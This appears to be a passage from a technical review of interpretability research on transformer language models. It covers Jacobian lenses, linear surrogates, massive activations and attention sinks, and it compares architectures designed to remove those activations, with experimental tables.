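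They used ten classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. At each layer *k*, the steering direction $v_k$ was the difference between the average last-token vectors of the two classes, scaled to length one. They then reduced each layer's Jacobian to 32 directions, one of them the steering direction and the other 31 chosen mostly from the directions into which earlier layers carry a steering vector. Multiplying the reduced matrices gave a predicted gain, the change in the final score per unit of steering. They compared it with a gain measured in the full model on other prompts:

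$$g_k = \frac{y(+\varepsilon v_k) - y(-\varepsilon v_k)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Here *y* is the average final score after the push, and ε is the length of the push. The mean rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was about 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large. The researchers see this as a sign that larger models are easier to describe with small linear models. However, the evidence comes from three sizes of one model family, and the trend did not hold in every task.

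The surrogate changes only the last token and holds all the others fixed, including the sink. This is exact for these interventions, because a push at the last token does not affect earlier ones. But the first token's keys, values and massive activations therefore stay the same, so the near-perfect correlation is not evidence about the effects of deleting them.

The pushes are also small, with a length of 0.1 in the main experiments and up to 0.5 in a robustness check. At one early layer, GPT-2 small responded most steeply once pushes reached a length of 20 to 26. The much shorter pushes used here therefore probably stay well within the range where derivatives are reliable, even if vector lengths differ in GPT-2-large.

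The formula for the measured gain also misses some nonlinearity. Suppose the score is $y_0 + g\varepsilon + q\varepsilon^2$. Subtracting the scores at $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ cancels the quadratic term, so the formula gives *g* however large *q* is. The close match therefore shows that 32 directions are enough to capture the relevant first derivatives, but not that the full response is linear. Deleting spikes and doubling them have very different effects, which a symmetric measurement would average.

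Nettasinghe and Joseph tested some finite shifts, using the predicted gains to spread steering over all layers with as little total energy (the sum of squared strengths) as possible. Steering all layers equally usually took more energy for the same shift, often two to five times as much. They took the proportions between layers from the surrogate but found the overall strength by trial in the full model. The results therefore support the predicted proportions but don't show whether the surrogate correctly predicts the size of a finite response.

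### The Jacobian lens and the first positions

The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is meant to show which words a hidden state makes the model likely to say. For each layer *l*, its averaged Jacobian is

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and, within each text, every pair of positions *t* and *t′* with *t′* ≥ *t*. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by $J_l$, then apply the final normalization and output matrix to get a ranked list of words.

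A few extreme cases can distort an average, and the researchers report that the individual Jacobians were sometimes heavy-tailed, so the method of averaging could matter. They tried medians and leaving out positions with unusually long vectors, and the results were fairly consistent across variants. Leaving out the first several tokens did not meaningfully improve the results in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

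Other users of the lens often leave out early positions. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes a reference procedure that excludes the first 16 positions and the last one, leaving 111 of 128. *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* also excludes the first 16 and gives attention sinks as the reason. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* skips the first four tokens for a lens on Qwen3.6-27B because their vectors were unusually long.

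The step-up block shows how one position could distort the average. In a layer just before that block, the derivative of a spike might be about 160 at the first token, as in the earlier estimate. Even if the other 127 positions contribute nothing to the same entry of the matrix, the average is 1.3. By comparison, the residual connection alone contributes 1 to each diagonal entry. The later cancellation of the spike would not necessarily remove this effect, because the step-down block reads a normalized vector that barely changes when the spikes grow or shrink together. The block therefore subtracts almost the same amount and leaves most of the change in place.

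*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found a pattern that partly fits this estimate. It compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens, which applies the final normalization and output matrix directly to an intermediate hidden state. It scored each lens by how highly it ranked the model's own top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

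Leaving early positions out of the fit greatly improved the Jacobian lens. The table gives the mean of the lens's median ranks in the early layers of GPT-2 small (lower is better).

| First positions left out | Mean median rank |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,320 |
| 16 | 1,937 |
| 32 | 408 |

Massive activations can't easily explain the whole improvement. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, so leaving out 16 positions should remove their direct contribution. Yet leaving out 32 improved the rank almost fivefold again. Tokens near the start also have little context, which may make their derivatives atypical. A fit that left out only the first token would separate the two explanations.

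In the replication, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the lens matrices left weights that traced back to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions. This sparse lens appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top predictions over 60 prompts, all common filler such as commas and spaces. The largest weights had therefore improved the ranking without revealing anything specific about the text.

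The replication is weak evidence against the lens. Its author, a self-described beginner, used at most 150 texts in the main comparison instead of 1,000. The original study also found that the Jacobian lens predicted the next token less accurately than the logit lens through most of the network. The Jacobian lens is mainly meant to recover intermediate concepts, such as an unstated step in a chain of reasoning, and it did this better than the logit lens. However, the replication's derivatives matched the effects of small real perturbations with a relative error below one in a million, so an error in the derivatives is unlikely to explain its result.

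Wang and Reid also warn that a few coordinates can dominate both the residual stream and the fitted Jacobians. They worked mainly with Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. To check whether deleting lens directions does more than remove large coordinates, they compared it with deleting only the largest coordinates and with deleting coordinates of matched variance. As another control, they set a row of the lens matrix to zero before deriving intervention directions from the matrix.

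### Adapting linear models to massive activations

Since replacing massive activations with their mean is almost harmless, a fitted linear model can treat them as constants. For token *t*, it could take the form

$$h_{l+1,t} \approx A\,h_{l,t} + b + z_t\,c$$

where $z_t$ is 1 at a spike token and 0 elsewhere. The vector *c* supplies the spike, so the matrix *A* doesn't have to create or copy it. An ordinary constant *b* can't do this, because it would add the same amount to every token. Models whose spikes differ in size between the first token and later ones need a separate constant for each group.

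Constants can make a linear model look accurate even if it ignores its input. *Verbalizable Representations* describes this problem in the tuned lens, which learns a matrix and a constant for each layer to predict the model's output. In Anthropic's comparison, the tuned lens clearly outperformed the logit lens in the early layers, but almost all of the improvement came from the constant, and the matrix was effectively the identity. A fitted model should therefore be reported with two scores, one for the constants alone and one for the improvement from the matrix.

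Spike tokens also need a separate evaluation. Leaving out a fixed number of positions is simple but misses spike tokens later in the text. Selecting tokens by vector length catches these too. If the linear model leaves out spike tokens, their keys and values should stay as they were in the original run, as in Nettasinghe and Joseph's model. Otherwise, an error at the sink could reach every later token.

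Errors are easier to compare after normalization. An error of length 3 perpendicular to an ordinary vector of length 32 changes the normalized vector by about 6, but the same error at the example spike token changes it by only about 0.06. A fit that first rescales every token's vector to the same length weights them equally, so a single spike token among 1,000 others can no longer determine the score.

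Rescaling also matters for comparisons between layers. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, points out that for any positive factors $a_l$ there is a network that computes the same function but has a residual stream $a_l$ times as long at layer *l*. Its lens matrices change to

$$\tilde J_l = \frac{a_{\mathrm{final}}}{a_l}\, J_l$$

The overall size of a Jacobian can therefore change while the model's behavior stays the same. Condition numbers and effective ranks are unaffected, because they depend only on ratios between singular values. But the share of eigenvalues larger than 1, which Fernando and Guitchounts put at 17% to 30% in Llama's middle layers, would change if the stream were rescaled by different amounts before and after a layer.

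The best way to test whether a linear model predicts finite changes is to make those changes and measure their effects. The test should cover several sizes of change and both directions separately, since a symmetric difference hides the contrast between growth and deletion. It may also require high numerical precision. In the GPT-2 replication, it needed 64-bit arithmetic because 32-bit rounding lost the effect of small changes to the vectors with very large norms in late layers.

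The test should also measure the model's predictions, because a change in an internal readout can misrepresent the effect on them. In Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri replaced three components of one layer with their values from another text. The three replacements shifted the Jacobian lens's readout by amounts within 12% of each other, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

Wang and Reid found a similar gap when they swapped one concept for another along lens directions in Pythia-2.8B. The new concept reached the model's top five predictions in 242 of 399 trials. But when the model had to use the new concept to answer a question, it gave the matching answer in only 5 of 90 trials. This may partly reflect the model's limited ability, since it answered only 19 of the 90 original questions correctly.

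Testing finite changes shows the range over which the Jacobian is accurate. If both spikes in the illustrative vector shrink together, its prediction is accurate to within 10% as long as they keep at least 90% of their size. This range covers a typical case of replacing the spikes with their mean values, but not deleting them. Relative error alone would make the range look too narrow, because when the spikes are halved, the prediction's error is only 0.34 in a normalized vector of length 64.

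A useful range also specifies which tokens, layers, directions and outputs it applies to. For the 32-dimensional surrogate, the range would cover pushes of up to 0.5 along the steering direction at the last token of a GPT-2 prompt, with all earlier tokens unchanged.

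## What models built to avoid massive activations show

If transformers need massive activations, models without them should predict text worse. Researchers have tested this by rewriting trained models in different coordinates and by training new models with different normalization or attention.

### Rotating the residual stream

An orthogonal matrix *Q* rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Without its learned gains, RMSNorm only rescales a vector to a fixed length, so the rotation can come before or after it:

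$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qh) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$$

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to rewrite trained models. It first merges the gains into the weight matrices that read the normalized vector, because gains scale each dimension differently and would break the equation. It then builds *Q* into every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the inverse of *Q* into every matrix that reads from the stream. The stream is rotated at every depth, but each block undoes the rotation as it reads, so the model's output is unchanged apart from rounding. *DFRot* (2024) and *ConQuR* (2026) rely on the same property.

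QuaRot uses a Hadamard matrix with random signs, whose entries all have magnitude $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions, each new value is the result of adding or subtracting every old value and dividing the total by 64. In the example vector with spikes of 2,600 and 1,500, the spikes alone give each new value a magnitude of 4,100/64 ≈ 64 or 1,100/64 ≈ 17, depending on whether they have the same sign in the sum. The other dimensions typically change this by about 0.5. The vector's norm is still 3,002, but none of its values reaches 100, so it has no massive activations under the 2024 definition.

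Zeroing the two largest values of the rotated vector would turn it by less than 2 degrees, compared with more than 89 degrees before the rotation. But the model still computes the same function, so it must be just as fragile. To do the original damage, one would have to subtract the rotated spikes, which means changing all 4,096 values together. The model therefore relies on a direction in the residual stream, and whether a single coordinate carries most of that direction depends on the basis.

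A rotation $Q$ also does not change the accuracy of local linear models. The Jacobian *J* of a step becomes $QJQ^\top$, which has the same singular values and eigenvalues, and the approximation errors stay the same length.

The argument doesn't explain why training aligns the direction with so few axes. Learned gains scale each axis separately, and optimizers such as Adam adjust the step size of each weight separately, so the effects of both depend on the choice of axes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues cite work that attributes the spikes to such optimizers. The argument also doesn't apply to the hidden units of a feed-forward block, because SiLU acts on each unit separately. Rotating the stream would spread the super weight of LLaMA2-7B over 4,096 weights, but all of them would still come from hidden unit 7890.

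Spreading out the outliers makes a model easier to quantize. Ashkboos and colleagues did this with LLaMA2-70B and stored its weights, activations and cached keys and values in 4 bits, which raised WikiText perplexity by at most 0.47.

### Training with other kinds of normalization

Rotation hides the spikes, but the model still depends on them. A new model may learn to work differently during training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio is the share of heads that have an attention sink.

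| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (RMSNorm before each block) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with QK norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gated attention, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gated attention, one gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
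| Gates that ignore the input, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Standard, loss counted only from position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. The QK version normalizes the block's input only for the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that acts on each value separately.

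All three designs reduce the largest activation at least sevenfold but keep their sinks. They also predict text slightly better than the standard model, so a model of this size doesn't need values in the thousands. The model in the last row has the opposite pattern, with far fewer sinks and a spike ten times larger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts, which this model never had to make.

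Sandwich norm, which normalizes both before and after each block, does not guarantee small activations or a robust model. Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 use it, yet Owen and colleagues found that activations in several of these models grow from layer to layer. In Gemma-3, they exceed 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit number format. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced these large values to the output normalization itself. In the deletion experiments, zeroing the massive activations was almost harmless in some of these models and did serious damage in others.

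### What DynamicTanh changes

DynamicTanh computes

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

for each dimension, with learned α, β and γ. No dimension affects another, so deleting a spike cannot enlarge the other values, as it does under RMSNorm. With α and γ set to 1 and β to 0, a spike of 2,600 becomes 1 and an ordinary value of 0.5 becomes 0.46. Zeroing both spikes of the illustrative vector would change the block's input by 1.4, in a vector of length 30. Under RMSNorm, the change was 90 in a vector of length 64.

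The Jacobian would still miss this change, because the derivative of tanh is practically zero at large values. But the error would be small and confined to two dimensions. This is the clearest reason to expect that a different design could make a model less sensitive to deletion, at least at the input to the next block. However, the DynamicTanh model's 61% sink ratio shows that its heads still identify the first token without a large spike. Deleting whatever they use to identify it might do as much damage.

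Results differ on how much DynamicTanh harms performance. In a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, Owen and colleagues found that it lowered the largest activation from 1,416 to 47 and average accuracy from 50.3% to 49.9%. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, got much worse results with 2 billion parameters. Training was stable only at their lowest learning rate, and the final loss was 2.216 instead of 1.964, or about 29% higher perplexity. Adding gates to the attention output and after each DynamicTanh step reduced the loss to 1.969. The good result at 7 billion parameters may therefore depend on the training settings.

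### Gates and learned biases

A sink lets a head add almost nothing to the residual stream. Gated attention provides this option directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output *o* of each head by a gate computed from the token's normalized vector:

$$o' = o \odot \sigma(W_\theta\,\tilde h)$$

The sigmoid function σ returns values between 0 and 1, so a head can switch off without attending to a sink. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity improved from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding 50% more heads instead, which used the same number of extra parameters, improved it only to 5.953.

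In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, gates removed most sinks only when their values depended on the current hidden state and differed between heads. Gates with values fixed after training left the sink ratio above 40%. This supports the view that sinks let each head switch off depending on the context.

Sun, Chen and colleagues had tried a different replacement. They gave every head an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, both learned parameters, so that its output becomes

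$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i\le t} e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\,v_i + e^{q_t\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\,v'}{\sum_{i\le t} e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}} + e^{q_t\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}}$$

The extra pair acts as an artificial sink that belongs to no token. GPT-2 models trained this way did not develop massive activations.

Owen and colleagues reproduced the reduction in massive activations in GPT-2, but the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, throughout training. The biases didn't work in their LLaMA model, where attention went to the artificial sink only in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the BOS token.

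| LLaMA model, 1 billion parameters | Largest activation | Median | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Key and value biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Biases and variance rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| DynamicTanh and variance rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

Variance rescaling keeps the spread of the weights near a target during training. It gave the best accuracy and cut the largest activation to a sixth of its size, but the model still meets the 2024 criterion because its median is very low. The model with biases alone has the largest activation of any version, but its median also rose, so the ratio of the two is only 488. The criterion is therefore a poor measure of success here. Attention remained concentrated in every version.

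Some released models now use learned sinks or gated attention. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found no massive activations in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has learned sinks, or in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next was only 38.5. Both models still have outlier dimensions that have large values at almost every token.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) compares newer attention designs but is much less informative. Its four models had about 1 million parameters each and were tested on at most 768 tokens. Adding a gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, but that share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the ungated model. The gates also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model of Qiu, Wang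 and colleagues. Two hybrid models with linear attention never learned the retrieval task.

When the standard model was trained to predict only the final answer instead of every token, the first token's share of attention fell to 4.9%, and retrieval accuracy stayed about the same. Attention sinks in these models therefore depend on the model having to produce an output at positions where there is little useful to attend to.

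### Moving the dependence into parameters

A model can have smaller activations and still depend on the same mechanism. Qiu, Huang and colleagues show this for outlier dimensions, which they call residual sinks. In one of their models, the outlier dimension has a learned gain as low as 0.004, so the block receives almost nothing from it. The dimension's main effect is to raise the divisor in RMSNorm, which shrinks the values in the other dimensions. If a token has a value of 58 in such a dimension and the rest of its vector has a length of 32, zeroing the 58 roughly doubles the other values the block receives.

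They then added a learned scaling vector λ before the normalization:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot h)$$

The largest activation in a 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954. But one entry of λ, the vector of scaling factors, had grown to 7.19, so a value of 100 in that dimension affects the divisor as much as a value of 719 would without the scaling. The spike is smaller in the residual stream, but the scaling enlarges it again just before the division.

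An alternative design adds a gate after RMSNorm that can shrink or pass each dimension directly. It reduced the largest activation to 430 and the loss to 1.951. The two designs respond differently to 4-bit quantization. This quantization is a finite perturbation because rounding slightly changes almost every weight and activation. The table gives average benchmark scores for mixture-of-experts models with about 24 billion parameters.

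| Design | 16-bit score | 4-bit score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.71 | 50.89 | 1.82 |
| Gated attention, scaling before RMSNorm | 52.99 | 49.84 | 3.15 |
| Gated attention, gate after RMSNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 1.36 |

The scaling vector cut this model's largest activation from 1,960 to 988 but increased the damage from rounding, so smaller activations don't guarantee a more robust model. But rounding introduces errors throughout the network, so the test is weak evidence of what happens when one large value is deleted.

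Experiments that capped activations during training address that question more directly. Without gated attention, a cap of 100 or lower made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Gated attention therefore lets a model learn to do almost entirely without large values, which capping alone does not achieve in a standard model.

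Gating can also reduce one type of attention sink while increasing another. Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with and without gated attention and counted the sinks of each type per image. Gating eliminated the sinks that let heads do nothing (from 0.25 to 0.00) but increased those that broadcast a shared vector from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate pathway for global information, trained with a penalty on broadcasting through attention, reduced this to 0.53. Image classification accuracy was 60% to 61% in all three cases.

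### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and answer. The design has two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from the scratch stream *D*, while the protected stream *C* only accumulates, and the model makes its final predictions from *C* alone:

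$$C_l = C_{l-1} + c_l\,P(D_l)$$

The gate $c_l$ controls how much of the scratch stream each block copies, and *P* is a learned map. If the double role caused the outliers, *C* should have none.

The table shows results for models with 290 million parameters. The outlier ratio is the average magnitude of the largest dimension divided by that of the median dimension. The last column compares the largest dimension's magnitude at the first token with its average over all tokens.

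| Stream | Outlier ratio | First token relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with QK norm | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams, protected | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, protected, with stronger penalty on copying | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Two streams, scratch | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The protected stream has an outlier, concentrated on the first token, and limiting copying made it more concentrated. Vemula concludes that the outliers are functional, because the model rebuilds them wherever it reads its answer.

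The evidence for this is weak. The outlier occurs in dimension 22 of both streams, and *P* starts training as the identity map, so the protected stream may inherit it. The standard model's outlier is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it closer to an outlier dimension than to a massive activation. The QK-norm model has almost no outlier at the first token and predicts about as well, so the outlier can't be essential at this scale. Vemula trained only one model per configuration and did not test what happens when the outlier is deleted. The experiment does count against the idea that a separate answer stream is enough to prevent outliers.

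### Weakening the sink in a finished model

In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues zeroed part of the first token's input to the attention block in every layer after the one where massive activations emerge. They zeroed the dimensions with the largest learned gains first. They also fine-tuned models with the same zeroing in place. The table gives average percent accuracy on five tasks.

| Dimensions masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask present during fine-tuning |
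|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

Partial masking weakened the sink and improved accuracy by up to half a point. Masking everything reduced accuracy on four of the five tasks to roughly chance. Shi and colleagues conclude that the sink is useful but too rigid, so weakening it helps but removing it does not.

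The partial masks may have left most of the spike intact. When the researchers instead masked the dimensions with the largest activations, accuracy on ARC-Challenge collapsed. Large gains and large activations therefore don't occur in the same dimensions. If the spike dimensions of Qwen3-4B have small gains, a mask that starts with the largest gains would cover them last. The contrast between 70% and 100% would then be due more to which dimensions were masked than to how much of the sink was left.

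Besides removing the spike, full masking sets the first token's key and value vectors to zero. The zero key gives a score of zero with every query, so heads can no longer control how much attention the token receives.

Fine-tuning the model with the full mask reverses most of the loss, much as BERT recovered when researchers removed its outlier dimensions before fine-tuning. But the recovery is incomplete, with accuracy of 14.6% instead of 20.3% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

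### Testing whether the sensitivity is gone

Perplexity, sink ratio and largest activation are all measured on an intact model. They can show that a model predicts well without massive activations, but they don't measure how it responds to changes in its hidden states. These are separate questions, because rotation removes every massive activation and leaves the model's response to any given change exactly the same.

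A fair test should therefore not depend on the choice of basis or the size of individual values. One option is to replace the first token's entire normalized vector, both in a standard model and in one trained without spikes. Replacing it with its average over many texts would show whether the model uses this vector as a constant. Replacing it with an ordinary token's vector would show how much the model depends on that constant. If the second replacement ruins both models, the new design has made the spike smaller, but the model still depends on the constant.

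Models with learned sinks need a different test because they store the constant in a parameter instead of an activation. Deleting that parameter might do as much damage as deleting a massive activation. Storing the constant in a parameter would still help a local linear model, since the parameter is the same for every text and changing a hidden state can't alter it.
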